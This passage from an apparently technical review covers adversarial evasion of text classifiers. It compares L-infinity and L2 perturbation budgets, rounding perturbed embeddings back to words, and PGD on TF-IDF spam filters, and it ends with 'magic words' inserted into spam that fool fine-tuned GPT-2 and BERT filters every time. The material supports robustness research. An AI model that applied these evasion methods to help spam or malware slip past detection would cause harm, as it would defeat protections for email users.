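
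An L-infinity limit permits a cube of changes and an L2 limit permits a ball, so a researcher could also convert between them by matching volume instead of length. For "prize today", the ball with the same volume as the ε = 0.5 cube has a radius of 0.67. The L2 attack then ends at a logit of −0.01, which barely evades the filter and is weaker than the L-infinity result of −0.15. With many coordinates, matching volume gives L2 a radius only about 48% as large as matching length does. If the slopes also follow a bell curve, L-infinity is again the stronger attack.

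L-infinity has a further weakness as a measure on embeddings, which is that it depends on the axes. In an image each axis is a pixel, but the axes of an embedding space are largely an accident of training. Suppose a developer rotated both word vectors in the example anticlockwise by about 27 degrees and rotated the weights with them. The filter would give every message the same score as before, and both L2 results would stay the same. The L-infinity attack with ε = 0.5, however, would now leave the logit at 0.23 and fail. (In a transformer the axes aren't completely interchangeable, because normalisation applies a separate learned weight to each coordinate.)

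### Longer messages

An L-infinity limit gives each token its own allowance. All the tokens in a message share one L2 limit, so its effect changes with message length. The table uses 768 numbers for each token and sets the L2 limit, ρ, to 2.77, which is the largest L2 change that ε = 0.01 allows in a 100-token message.

| Tokens | Total L2 length permitted by ε = 0.01 | Even share per token of ρ = 2.77 |
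|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 6.20 | 0.12 |

Consider a filter that averages the word vectors and then takes a weighted sum. Each token's slopes are inversely proportional to the number of tokens. Under L-infinity, the extra tokens exactly offset the smaller slopes, so the attack lowers the logit by the same amount at any length. Under a fixed L2 limit on the whole message, the attack lowers the logit only a fifth as much for a 500-token email as for a 20-token text message. A researcher who used the same ρ for both could mistake the smaller change allowed per token for greater robustness on email.

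An L2 limit on each token separately avoids this. The best attack then moves every word against its own slopes and lowers the logit by ρ times the sum of the lengths of the words' slope vectors. In "prize today" those lengths are 2.24 and 0.22. If each word may move by 0.71, the distance it moved under L-infinity, the logit falls by 1.74 to −0.24. This lies between the L-infinity result and the whole-message L2 result of −0.75 because the per-token limit permits more changes than the cube and fewer than the ball.

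The whole-message limit also lets the attack put all of its change into one word. At 100 tokens, that word could move by 2.77, ten times the 0.28 that a matched per-token limit would allow. This is closer to a spammer's word swap, which changes one row of the embedding grid by a large amount and leaves the other rows alone. The per-token limit instead tests whether slight changes to every word could add up to an evasion, and no spammer can make such changes directly.

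Whichever limit researchers choose, they need to leave padding out of the conversion too. For the five-word fragment from the first section, matching ρ to the padded grid would make the budget 8.4 times too large. The training algorithm in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) takes each text's length and an L2 radius as inputs.

### Fair ways to compare the norms

Setting ρ = ε√n for each message gives both attacks the same maximum length of change, so comparing them shows whether it is more damaging to spread that change evenly or to concentrate it. This is a reasonable default if the researcher remembers that an exact L2 attack can't do worse than an L-infinity attack at this setting. If L2 PGD does worse, its search has missed a more damaging change.

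Another approach is to find the smallest limit at which each message's label flips. For a weighted sum, this is the logit divided by the dual norm of the slopes. The label of "Prize today" flips at an L-infinity limit of ε = 1.5 / 3.3 = 0.45 or an L2 limit of ρ = 1.5 / 2.25 = 0.67. Each attack makes the smaller change by its own measure. The smallest L-infinity change has an L2 length of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the L2 attack, and the smallest L2 change moves one coordinate by 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the L-infinity attack.

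*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) measures robustness by the maximal safe radius, the largest distance around a text within which no change alters its classification. The paper measures this distance between word vectors, using L2 as a rough guide to similarity of meaning or L-infinity to compare the robustness of different models. It assumes that every embedding dimension runs from 0 to 1, which gives the radius a reference scale. An attack alone can only put an upper bound on the radius, since a better search might find a smaller change that alters the classification.

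The choice of norm can reverse which of two filters is easier to fool. Suppose a second filter gives "prize today" the same logit of 1.5 but has a slope of 0.9 or −0.9 in each of the four coordinates. The smallest L-infinity budget that flips it is ε = 0.42, slightly less than the first filter requires, but the smallest L2 budget is ρ = 0.83, which is clearly more. The first filter relies mostly on "prize", so an L2 attack can concentrate on that word. An L-infinity attack works better on the second filter because it can change all four coordinates at once, and their small effects on the logit add up.

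A test of these two filters at ε = 0.43 would find only the second one vulnerable, and a test at ρ = 0.7 would find only the first. Plotting the success rate against the budget, with one curve per norm, avoids relying on a single setting. For an exact attack, the curve's height at a given budget is the share of messages whose smallest flipping budget is no larger than that, so the curve contains the same information as the list of smallest budgets. It also shows where the order of two filters' vulnerability reverses and where an attack's success rate stops rising.

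### Do longer embeddings make a classifier easier to attack?

An L-infinity attack adds up effects over all coordinates, so longer embeddings might help the attacker. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* supports this for networks with standard starting weights. It scales the budget with the number of coordinates, d, in the same way as matched length, so the budget is constant for L-infinity and proportional to √d for L2. The damage is then proportional to d times the average absolute slope under either norm. To stay robust, a network would need slopes that shrink faster than 1/d, but with starting weights of variance 1/d they shrink only like 1/√d. The damage therefore grows like √d, so four times as many coordinates would double it.

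Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, varied the embedding length in sentiment classifiers built on LSTMs, an older type of model. For each of two datasets, IMDB film reviews and Twitter posts, they trained ten models with embeddings of 100 to 1,100 numbers. Their black-box attack produced real text. It ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the model's output, then replaced them with synonyms in that order until the label flipped. They attacked each model and tested the resulting texts on all ten.

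| Accuracy | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 91–95% | 78.6–82.0% |
| On texts made against the same model | 22–33% | 56.4–67.0% |
| On texts made against another model | 68–86% | 65.0–74.8% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that an attack works well only on models with the same embedding length as the one it was made for. Their design can't establish this, because the only model with the same length was always the one the attack was made for. Attacks often weaken on other models, whatever their dimensions. Testing the attack on a second, separately trained model with the same embedding length would have distinguished the two explanations.

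The results also don't clearly support the idea that longer embeddings are more vulnerable. Assuming that texts a model misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, the success rate on Twitter falls from 28% at 100 dimensions to 18% at 1,100. On IMDB it moves between 65% and 77% without a steady trend. The IMDB accuracies are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test reviews, so differences of a few points may be chance. These results don't refute the √d argument, because it concerns gradient attacks with a limit on the norm, and the synonym attack had no such limit.

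The distances between original and attacked reviews are more useful for choosing a norm. As the embeddings grew from 200 to 1,100 numbers, the median distance rose from 178 to 388 in L1, hardly changed in L2 (15.9 and 15.1) and fell from 3.4 to 2.1 in L-infinity. So whether the attacks on longer embeddings made larger changes depends on the norm. These distances aren't suitable as budgets for an attack on the embedding grid, though, because the study seems to have compared one summary vector per review. The ratio of L1 to L2 at 200 dimensions is 11.2, close to the 0.8 × √200 = 11.3 expected of a single vector of 200 numbers.

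Chattopadhyay and colleagues defended against attacks by having three or five models with different embedding lengths vote. The vote classified 64% to 86% of the attacked IMDB texts correctly, but the attacker had targeted only single models, not the vote. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, adapted their attacks to a pair of combined classifiers and reliably evaded both.

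### Measured comparisons on text

No published study appears to have run FGSM, L-infinity PGD and L2 PGD on the embeddings of the same spam filter. Hummel and colleagues ran gradient attacks only on images, and only under L-infinity. Sooksatra and colleagues attacked a text classifier's vectors with FGSM alone, because it is fast and sufficient to show that their approach works. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reviews earlier attacks, including a spam attack based on PGD and another that uses embedding gradients to pick harmless synonyms. It reports that the synonym attack lowered the accuracy of neural spam filters by over 15%, but it does not compare norms.

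There is more evidence on norms in adversarial training, where researchers measure the trained model's accuracy rather than an attack's success. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained BERT on 1,000 examples from Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions. They updated a small set of added weights and perturbed the embeddings in a single step, using the same values of ε for each norm. Without perturbations, accuracy was 66.42%.

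| ε | Accuracy with L-infinity | Accuracy with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75% | 70.24% |
| 0.1 | 2.80% | 70.18% |
| 0.01 | 4.41% | 68.32% |
| 0.001 | 63.03% | 67.80% |
| 0.0001 | 72.86% | 66.88% |

With a limit of 0.01, L-infinity training made the classifier almost useless, while L2 training slightly improved it. The best limits were 0.0001 for L-infinity and 1 for L2, a factor of 10,000 apart. Only part of this gap comes from the difference in the length of the changes each limit allows. For a question of 20 tokens, limits that allow changes of the same length would differ by a factor of about 124. The pseudocode for the L2 version also divides the gradient by its length over a whole batch of questions. If the code does the same, all questions in a batch share one limit, which would explain more of the gap.

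Cohen and colleagues preferred L-infinity partly because typing errors, deleted words and similar noise shifted a sentence's vector by small amounts in many coordinates. This argument is reasonable for a single sentence vector but weaker for a grid of token embeddings, where replacing one word changes only one row. *RobustSentEmbed* (2024) also found L-infinity better than L1 and L2 for training, as measured by sentence similarity scores. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* used random starts and got better results with 20 steps of PGD than with one in most of its experiments.

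*SemAttack* (2022) compares L1 and L2 in an attack on a Chinese text classifier built on BERT. It uses the norm to penalize the size of the change rather than to set a fixed limit. With L1, the attack succeeded less often overall than with L2 but changed fewer words, as we would expect from a penalty that favors a few large changes.

Drichel and colleagues offer the closest comparison of L-infinity and L2 PGD, on a different kind of security classifier. Malware often generates long lists of domain names to contact its operator, and the classifier tries to recognise them. It represents each character as 128 numbers and accepts names of up to 63 characters, so its grid has 8,064 coordinates. Drichel and colleagues ran both versions of PGD for 50 steps at ten budgets each. They left out FGSM because they saw no reason why an attacker able to use it couldn't use PGD.

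Their largest budgets, ε = 1 for L-infinity and ρ = √8,064 (about 89.8) for L2, permit changes of the same maximum length, and they treated both as no limit. The smaller budgets don't match. The fifth L-infinity budget, 0.08, permits a length of 7.2, but the fifth L2 budget is 5. Comparing the two lists entry by entry would therefore favour L-infinity at every budget except the largest.

On the ordinary classifier, 98% to 100% of the malicious names altered by the embedding-space attacks were classified as harmless, which is too close to 100% to show a clear difference between the norms. A difference appeared once Drichel and colleagues rounded each altered vector to the nearest valid character. With one way of rounding, 96.6% of the names from L-infinity PGD evaded the classifier, compared with 79.7% from L2 PGD. These shares include names that the classifier would have missed anyway. The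 L-infinity names differed from the originals by 12.7 character edits on average and the L2 names by 10.1. This fits the pattern in "prize today", where L-infinity moved both words and L2 mostly one. With a stronger way of rounding, which also tried every permitted length for the name, at least 99.7% of the names from each attack evaded the classifier.

The order was different on a classifier trained on attacked embeddings. In the one training run with full figures, L2 PGD evaded it with 23% of names and L-infinity PGD with 5.1%. After the same rounding as before, the shares were 31% for L2 and 42% for L-infinity. If these attacks used the largest budgets, as the figures for the ordinary classifier suggest, both should have reached 100% before rounding. An unlimited attack could have found the rounded names, so L-infinity PGD missed many changes that would have worked. Its 5.1% is therefore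 not evidence that the classifier resists L-infinity changes.

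## Turning perturbed vectors back into words by nearest neighbour

Drichel and colleagues could turn altered vectors back into usable domain names because domain names use only a few dozen characters and almost any sequence of them is valid. A spam filter's vocabulary has thousands of words, and most sequences of them are nonsense. The simplest way to get text out of an embedding-space attack is still to replace every altered vector with the nearest one in the lookup table and write down its word. This is called nearest-neighbour decoding, or rounding.

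*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) had shown why a step like this was needed. It applied FGSM directly to a text and changed the classifier's verdict, but the new text was unreadable. In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) instead searched in the embedding space and rounded the result to the nearest word vectors. Their method can move the word vectors using FGSM, the unsigned gradient (which works like the one-step L2 attack in the previous section) or DeepFool, another attack from image research.

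DeepFool searches for the smallest change to the input that crosses the decision boundary. If the logit z is a weighted sum of the inputs with slopes g, that change is −z · g / ‖g‖₂². If the filter is nonlinear, DeepFool recomputes the slopes and repeats the step until the label changes.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on IMDB film reviews and two sets of Reuters newswires. They reported high-quality adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words, and in many cases changing one word was enough. But they withdrew the paper two days after posting it, noting that it lacked "some crucial details" and that they would resubmit a full version. Their results are therefore best treated as being of historical interest, and later studies that used the method as a baseline for their own attacks provide better evidence.

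### Rounding "prize today"

The two-word filter from the previous section needs a larger vocabulary before an attacker can round perturbed vectors to the nearest word. Suppose its vocabulary contains "prize" at (1, 0), "today" at (0, −1), and three new words: "award" at (1.2, −0.4), "meeting" at (−1, 1.5) and "tomorrow" at (−0.8, −1.8). The original message, "prize today", has a logit of 1.5.

| Attack | Logit before rounding | Text after rounding | Logit after rounding | Verdict |
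|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.5 | −0.15 | prize tomorrow | 1.26 | spam |
| L2, ρ = 1.0 | −0.75 | prize today | 1.5 | spam |
| L-infinity, ε = 1.0 | −1.8 | meeting tomorrow | −4.24 | ham |
| L2, ρ = 2.0 | −2.99 | meeting today | −4.0 | ham |

All four attacks evade the filter before rounding. At ε = 0.5, the vector for "prize" moves to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from "prize" and 1.14 from "award", the next nearest word, so it rounds back to "prize". The vector for "today" moves to (−0.5, −1.5) and rounds to "tomorrow", but this swap has little effect because the filter gives the second word little weight. With ρ = 1.0, both words round back, leaving the original message. DeepFool does no better, since it moves the message only 0.67, just far enough to reach the boundary.

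The larger budgets produce text that the filter marks as ham, but the text no longer contains the offer. The filter is right to classify "meeting tomorrow" as ham, and the message is useless to a spammer, but a researcher who counted changed labels would record two successes.

A person trying to disguise the offer might write "award today", but its logit of 2.3 is more spam-like than the original's. Every two-word message from this vocabulary that begins with "prize" or "award" has a logit of at least 1.26. "Meeting prize" keeps the word "prize" and has a logit of −3.7, but rounding won't produce it, because the attack pushes the second vector away from "prize". Rounding also replaces each word in place and can't insert new ones, so it can't reproduce the old trick of padding spam with innocent text.

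The result can depend on how the attacker measures "nearest". The table uses straight-line distance, but many researchers use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With ρ = 1.0, the vector for "prize" ends at about (0.11, 0.44), which is closest to "prize" by straight-line distance but closest to "meeting" by cosine similarity. Cosine rounding would therefore turn the same perturbation into "meeting today", which the filter would classify as ham.

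Gong and colleagues judged the quality of their texts by Word Mover's Distance. This is the least total distance that the words of one text must move through the embedding space to become the words of another, with each word weighted by its share of the text. From "prize today", the distance is 0.22 to "award today", 0.57 to "prize tomorrow" and 1.25 to "meeting today". In this example the near-synonym is closest, as a reader would expect. But the measure relies on distances between word vectors, as rounding does, so if two words with opposite meanings have similar vectors, swapping one for the other gives only a small distance.

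### How far a vector can move before its word changes

Let e be a word's vector, w the vector of another word and D the distance between them. After a change δ, the altered vector is closer to w than to e only if

δ · (w − e) / D > D / 2

The left side is how far the vector has moved in the direction of w. This can't exceed the total length of the move, so a vector that moves less than half the distance to the nearest other word rounds back to the original word. If this holds for every word in a message, rounding restores the original message.

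A word can also round back after a longer move. "Prize" is only 0.45 from "award", so the rule guarantees that it rounds back only if it moves less than 0.22. At ε = 0.5 it moves 0.71 and still rounds back, because it moves away from "award". It becomes "meeting", which is 2.5 away, only when ε reaches about 0.89 or ρ reaches about 1.28. The unrounded attacks flip the verdict at ε = 0.45 and ρ = 0.67, so an attacker who needs real words must roughly double either budget.

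The gap can be much larger in a real filter. With 768 coordinates, two random directions are almost at right angles. If the other words of a 30,000-word vocabulary lay in random directions from "prize", all at a distance D, the direction best aligned with an attack would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. The vector would have to move more than three times D before another word became the nearest. That word would be the one closest to the attack's direction, and it might have nothing to do with prizes. Real embeddings aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why an attack may change no words at a small budget and produce nonsense at a large one.

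*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far apart the tokens are in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. For each of its 30,522 tokens, it computed the L-infinity distance to the nearest other token. The median was 0.106, and the distance was between 0.072 and 0.134 for the middle 80% of tokens. The closest pair was 0.030 apart. By the half-distance rule, an attack with ε below 0.015 can't change any token if the decoder also measures distance by L-infinity. (The thresholds would differ for straight-line distance or cosine similarity.)

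*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* studied perturbations with an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7% of the distance between the closest pair of token embeddings. It presents them as a model of continuous attacks, not of word substitutions. A region that small around a message contains no other sequence of real tokens of the same length. Proof that a spam filter's verdict stays the same throughout the region would therefore rule out many embedding-space attacks but no word swaps.

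*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) used a toy classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words to measure the L-infinity distances from words to their synonyms, their antonyms and misspellings with a letter missing. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance to a misspelling, and a radius of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms.

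These distances also vary within a vocabulary. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) found that rare words in BERT lie farther from their neighbours than common ones do. FGSM moves every word's vector by the same length, so common words should tend to change first as the budget grows. If a filter relies mainly on rarer words, such as "refinance", rounding may replace the harmless words around them and leave the words that signal spam in place, much as "prize today" became "prize tomorrow".

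Tests have shown that rounding perturbed vectors to the nearest token can remove an attack entirely. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbed embeddings to help a model learn a series of tasks. When it mapped each vector back to a token by cosine similarity, no token changed on any task. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) used perturbations to attack a model, but the attack failed after rounding, which moved the vectors too far for it to work.

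### Success rates on film reviews and toxic comments

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) measured how often a rounded attack fools a classifier. They used FGSM and DeepFool with rounding as baselines for their own attack, which finds the most important words and then misspells them or replaces them with similar ones. They trained three types of classifier (logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM) on each of three datasets: short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, longer ones from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The table gives the success rates, followed in brackets by the share of words changed.

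| Data and classifier | FGSM with rounding | DeepFool with rounding | Their own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, logistic | 32.4% (4.3%) | 35.2% (4.9%) | 92.7% (6.1%) |
| Rotten Tomatoes, convolutional | 25.7% (7.5%) | 28.5% (5.4%) | 85.1% (9.8%) |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | 25.0% (6.6%) | 24.4% (11.3%) | 80.2% (10.2%) |
| IMDB, logistic | 41.1% (8.7%) | 30.0% (5.8%) | 95.2% (4.9%) |
| IMDB, convolutional | 36.2% (10.6%) | 23.9% (2.7%) | 90.5% (4.2%) |
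| IMDB, LSTM | 31.5% (9.0%) | 26.3% (3.6%) | 86.7% (6.9%) |
| Toxic comments, logistic | 33.9% (5.4%) | 29.7% (7.3%) | 92.3% (10.3%) |
| Toxic comments, convolutional | 26.3% (6.2%) | 27.0% (9.9%) | 82.5% (10.8%) |
| Toxic comments, LSTM | 28.6% (8.8%) | 30.3% (10.3%) | 94.8% (9.5%) |

Some of the gradient's information survives rounding. When Li and colleagues modified a random 10% of the words, they fooled the classifiers at most 2.7% of the time. Rounded FGSM changed a similar or smaller share of words and succeeded in at least a quarter of cases on every classifier. But it always succeeded far less often than the attack that edited the text itself, even where both changed about the same number of words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) likewise describes attacks that use gradients at the embedding layer as efficient but unlikely to succeed.

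Even these success rates may overstate how well rounding works, because Li and colleagues didn't measure how well the rounded texts kept their meaning. They thought the baselines succeeded too rarely for the comparison to be worthwhile. They had also noticed that in word2vec, a widely used set of word vectors, "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst". Replacing "worst" with "better" turns a bad review into a good one, so a classifier that changes its label in response is working properly. Similarly, in the toxic comment dataset, which is the closest to spam, a comment could pass because it is no longer abusive.

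### Word salad

In 2020 other researchers gave the rounded attacks a broader test that did measure meaning. They compared the three rules that Gong and colleagues had used, each followed by rounding, with three other attacks called TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler. HotFlip uses gradients to choose among real tokens, and TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. They attacked three sentiment classifiers: a convolutional network, an LSTM that reads in both directions, and a version of that LSTM with attention, which lets it weight some words more than others. The texts were Yelp restaurant reviews of two lengths and short film reviews.

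An attack that rewrites more of a text can usually fool more classifiers, so comparing success rates alone would favour the most destructive method. The researchers instead adjusted each attack until it lowered accuracy to about the same level, then compared the quality of the texts. For the Yelp reviews, the levels were very roughly 90%, 80% and 70%. They measured overlap with the original using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and runs from 0 to 100. Separate automatic scores measured fluency and similarity of meaning, and higher (or less negative) is better for both.

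These are the results for the shorter Yelp reviews and the LSTM with attention, which was 96.8% accurate before the attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy | Overlap | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, mild | 93.0% | 34.6 | 17.4 | −25.9 |
| FGSM, strong | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 | −34.5 |
| Unsigned gradient, mild | 93.4% | 29.1 | 10.1 | −17.7 |
| Unsigned gradient, strong | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
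| DeepFool, mild | 94.7% | 20.1 | 61.7 | −20.6 |
| DeepFool, strong | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 | −12.6 |
| HotFlip, strong | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| TextFooler, strong | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |

The strong version of FGSM fooled the classifier on about a quarter of the reviews it had labelled correctly, but it replaced most of the text. If replaced words fall at random, its BLEU score of 2.7 corresponds to replacing roughly three words in four. The mild version fooled the classifier on only about 4% of reviews, and its BLEU score of 34.6 still corresponds to replacing about one word in three by the same arithmetic. HotFlip and TextFooler reduced accuracy by a similar amount while leaving most of the text unchanged.

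One rounded attack kept the text much closer to the original than the others, mainly because it did so little. This was the mild unsigned gradient attack on the convolutional network, which scored 89.0 for overlap and 80.0 for meaning but lowered accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.4%. On the short film reviews, none of the rounded attacks could bring accuracy down to the lowest level, about 30%, which HotFlip reached by changing one word per review.

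A fluency score alone would be misleading. The strong DeepFool attack on the LSTM without attention scored 0.5 for fluency, better than TextFooler did against any of the classifiers, but its overlap score was 2.9. A spammer who wanted fluent text with no resemblance to the original message could write a new message much more easily.

The researchers asked crowd workers to rate only the three best methods, so they rated no rounded attacks. For each method, the workers saw 50 Yelp reviews at each of two accuracy levels, where the attack could reach them. At the lower level, they considered 74% of TextFooler's texts good paraphrases, but 81% of HotFlip's and 91% of TYC's bad ones. They also found the original sentiment in only 69% of TextFooler's texts, 57% of HotFlip's and 33% of TYC's, compared with 86% of unaltered reviews. Many of the attacks had fooled the classifier by changing what the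 review said. This problem is not limited to rounding, and a spam experiment would have it too if nobody checked that the altered messages still carried the offer.

The researchers also tested whether texts that the same three methods had made for other models could fool a separately trained BERT classifier. TYC's texts worked best and TextFooler's worked least well, although TextFooler's were the best by most measures. The researchers suggested that this was because TextFooler changes as few words as possible, which moves a text only just across one classifier's boundary. A spammer who prepares messages on a substitute filter would have to allow for this.

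They concluded that mapping perturbed word embeddings directly back to words isn't workable for language. According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), one reason for the incoherent text is that the method of Gong and colleagues treats all tokens as equally vulnerable and replaces every one with its nearest neighbour.

That description doesn't fit the baselines of Li and colleagues, which changed only 3% to 11% of the words. The difference could come from the budget ε or from whether the search may return the original word. If it may, most tokens stay the same at a moderate budget, and more change as ε grows. If it must return a different word, every token changes at any budget. A success rate for "FGSM with nearest-neighbour search" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher gives both the budget and the rule for the original word.

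### Changing one word, or training a decoder

Rounding only the word that moved most is an obvious way to avoid incoherent text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* did this with perturbations that point toward real words. In one example, changing "this" to "that" switched a sentiment classifier's prediction from negative to positive without altering the meaning. In another, the swap left a sentence's grammatical error in place, but the model now classified the sentence as correct. Both swaps made the classifier wrong without changing the true label, as an evasion attack requires. These are selected examples, though, and don't show how often the method works. On "prize today" with ρ = 2.0, the word that moves most is "prize", which still becomes "meeting".

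Sooksatra and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour search with a trained decoder. They jointly trained an encoder to turn text into vectors, a decoder to reconstruct the text from them, and a classifier to label the vectors. The attack applies FGSM to the encoded vector, and the decoder turns the result into tokens. Unlike a separate search for each word, a decoder can learn which words go together. But its training rewards reproducing the original text, so it may undo a small perturbation. The training also doesn't reward preserving a spammer's offer under a large one.

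Even a sequence of tokens that evades the filter may change when it is written out as text and tokenized again. If the decoder returns the word pieces "pri" and "ze", the message will contain "prize", which the filter may look up as a single token with a different vector. The decoder may also return padding or a marker that a sender can't type. An attacker can exclude those entries from the search, but the only reliable test is to write out the message, run it through the whole filter from the cleaning step onward, and check that it passes and still conveys the offer.

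## Projected gradient descent on word-count spam filters

In a filter that counts words, each coordinate belongs to one word, so an attacker can raise a coordinate by typing that word. In *Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied PGD to the TF-IDF vectors of emails and then turned the results into emails. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, Wang's team tested four types of classifier: support vector machines (SVMs), k-nearest neighbours, decision trees and logistic regression. An SVM in its simplest form is a weighted sum, trained to leave the widest possible margin between spam and legitimate email.

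Cheng, Xu, Li and Ding (2022) extended the attack in *Adversarial email generation against spam detection models through feature perturbation*, using the Enron, Ling and Tutorial email collections. Tang and Li (2025) report in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* that Cheng and colleagues ran PGD on an SVM, then tested the resulting emails on the same SVM, SVMs with different input features, and other classifiers, including a decision tree. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and a gradient-based attack on it must use a perturbation computed on another model.

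Tang and Li write that the attack was effective at every level of access, and Hotoğlu and colleagues write that it significantly reduced accuracy. Neither account gives the norm, the budget, or the accuracy before and after the altered vectors were converted to emails, so they don't show how much of the attack's success remained after the conversion.

### Two ways to turn altered values into an email

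Wang and colleagues tried two conversions. One approximates the altered TF-IDF values in the text. The attacker solves the TF-IDF formula for the count, where IDF is the formula's logarithm:

count = TF-IDF value × words in the email ÷ IDF

Suppose "meeting" appears in a tenth of the training emails, which gives it an IDF of log 10, or 2.3. To reach a TF-IDF value of 0.05 in a 100-word email, the spammer needs 2.2 occurrences, which rounds to two. A value of 0.01 needs 0.43 occurrences, which rounds to none. Small perturbations can therefore disappear, as they do in nearest-neighbour decoding. Larger perturbations can lower the value of "mortgage" to zero, which requires the spammer to delete the word that describes the offer.

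The other conversion adds selected words to the original email without changing its existing text. This keeps the offer intact, but it can only raise word counts, so the spammer can't use the part of the perturbation that lowers them.

Inserting words can still lower the TF-IDF values of words already in the email, because each value depends on the email's length. Suppose the words of a 20-word spam message add 3 to its logit and the filter's constant term is −2, so the logit is 1. If the spammer adds 20 words that the filter gives no weight, the original words' values halve and the logit falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the message passes as ham. Many programs also scale every TF-IDF vector to an L2 length of 1, and extra words then shrink the other values in a similar way. Padding with neutral words has no effect on a filter that uses raw counts.

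### What each norm does to word counts

Vakanski extends the "cheap mortgage" example with two words that the filter associates with ham, "Eugene" and "Oregon", each with a weight of −1.0. Adding both names lowers the message's score from 2.5 to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.0, so it passes. A gradient attack on the counts can reach the threshold with smaller changes:

| Version | cheap | mortgage | Eugene | Oregon | Score |
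|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Smallest L-infinity change | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Smallest L2 change | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Both names inserted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Word counts are whole numbers, so no email can contain a third of the word "Oregon". With a full vocabulary, the L-infinity change is even less realistic, because it changes the value of every word that has any weight. In a filter trained on 10,000 emails, no word's IDF can exceed log 10,000, or about 9.2. To raise an absent word's TF-IDF value to 0.01, the word must therefore make up at least 0.11% of the email. At most about 920 words can do so at once, however long the email is. If the filter treats 5,000 words as evidence of ham, no email can match an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.01, which raises the values of all 5,000.

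An L2 attack changes each word's value in proportion to its weight, but the words it changes most are not always the best ones to insert. In an email of n words, one occurrence of a word changes the score by its weight × IDF ÷ n. Suppose "meeting" has a weight of −2 and an IDF of 2.3, while a rarer name has a weight of −1.5 and an IDF of 6.9. The L2 attack changes "meeting" more, but inserting the name lowers the score more than twice as much.

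Some filters record only whether a word is present (1) or absent (0). Any two emails with different words are then exactly 1 apart in L-infinity, so a budget permits every word change if it is at least 1 and none otherwise. Changing k words gives an L2 distance of √k, so ρ = 3 permits up to nine changes. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) used such features on the TREC 2007 corpus and counted how many words an attacker had to change. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, instead weighted changes to each feature separately, so a researcher could count a change to "mortgage" more heavily than a change to "meeting".

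Gradient attacks can also limit how many features they change. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes one called JSMA, which increases the most influential feature, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered a set number of features. On a word-count filter, that number is how many different words have their counts changed, which is close to what a spammer would care about.

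### Magic words

To choose which words to insert, Tang and Li trained an SVM on 64% of a dataset and ran PGD on randomly chosen spam from another 16%. They took the words whose values moved most in the perturbations that changed the SVM's classification, then kept only those that occurred in ham and never in spam. They call these "magic words".

The Enron emails yielded 11 magic words, including "kaminski", "sitara" and "enrononline". LingSpam, whose ham comes from a mailing list for linguists, yielded 23, including "phonetic", "grammar" and "workshop". The SMS Spam Collection yielded 69, which Tang and Li considered too many to add to a text message, so they didn't attack that dataset.

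A linear SVM has a constant gradient, so the attacker hardly needs PGD. A single L2 step ranks the words exactly by weight. A single L-infinity step gives no useful ranking, because it changes every word's value by ε unless the value would fall below zero. Repeated steps help an L2 attack only when the program resets negative values to zero, which leaves part of the budget for other words. The attack should also use the gradient of the SVM's score rather than that of its usual training loss, which is zero for spam the filter catches by a wide margin.

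Tang and Li then added the words to test spam and gave it to GPT-2 and BERT, two language models they fine-tuned as spam filters. They call this a black-box attack because it doesn't use the language models' gradients. But the attacker still had labelled mail from the collection used to train the target models, and an outsider without Enron's ham would have trouble guessing a word such as "sitara".

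The table gives the share of spam that each model missed after two rounds of training.

| Position of the magic words | Enron, GPT-2 | Enron, BERT | LingSpam, GPT-2 | LingSpam, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
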